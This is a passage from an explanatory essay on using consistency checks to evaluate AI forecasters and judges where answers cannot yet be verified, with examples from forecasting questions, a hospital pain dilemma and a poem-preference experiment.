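Once questions resolve, evaluators can check whether consistency was a good guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Evaluators can score a forecaster on these checks now and measure its accuracy within a few years. Until then, a poor score is a good reason for caution, while a good score is modest evidence in the forecaster's favour, provided nobody trained it on the checks.

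Evaluators can't run this comparison on questions whose answers they can't learn, so they have to assume that the link between consistency and accuracy on answered questions also holds for unanswered ones. This assumption is more reasonable for chess positions, since an engine that misjudged most of them would lose games. It is weaker for the hospital's question about pain. An AI system could give coherent answers about every drug, dose and brain recording under either theory of which recordings indicate pain, and no patient could tell the hospital which theory was right.

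A failed test still helps in such cases. Suppose a system gives a 3% chance that the hospital's patients feel pain and a 90% chance that they don't. The nearest consistent answers are 6.5% and 93.5%. The hospital buys the second drug if the chance of pain is above 5%, so correcting the inconsistency changes its decision, even though the test can't show which original answer was wrong.

When a question has no agreed answer, "accuracy" means agreement with a chosen standard. In the task on helpful replies, the standard was the majority opinion of four people. Wen and colleagues also imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a model to choose the better poem from each pair. ICM matched this person's preferences no better than chance, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with quality. The model's standard and this person's can both be perfectly consistent,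 and no check on their answers could show whose taste is better. A consistency test can still show that someone isn't applying any standard steadily, as it did with the bail decisions. People who disagree about bail can agree that an extra crime should not help a suspect get it.
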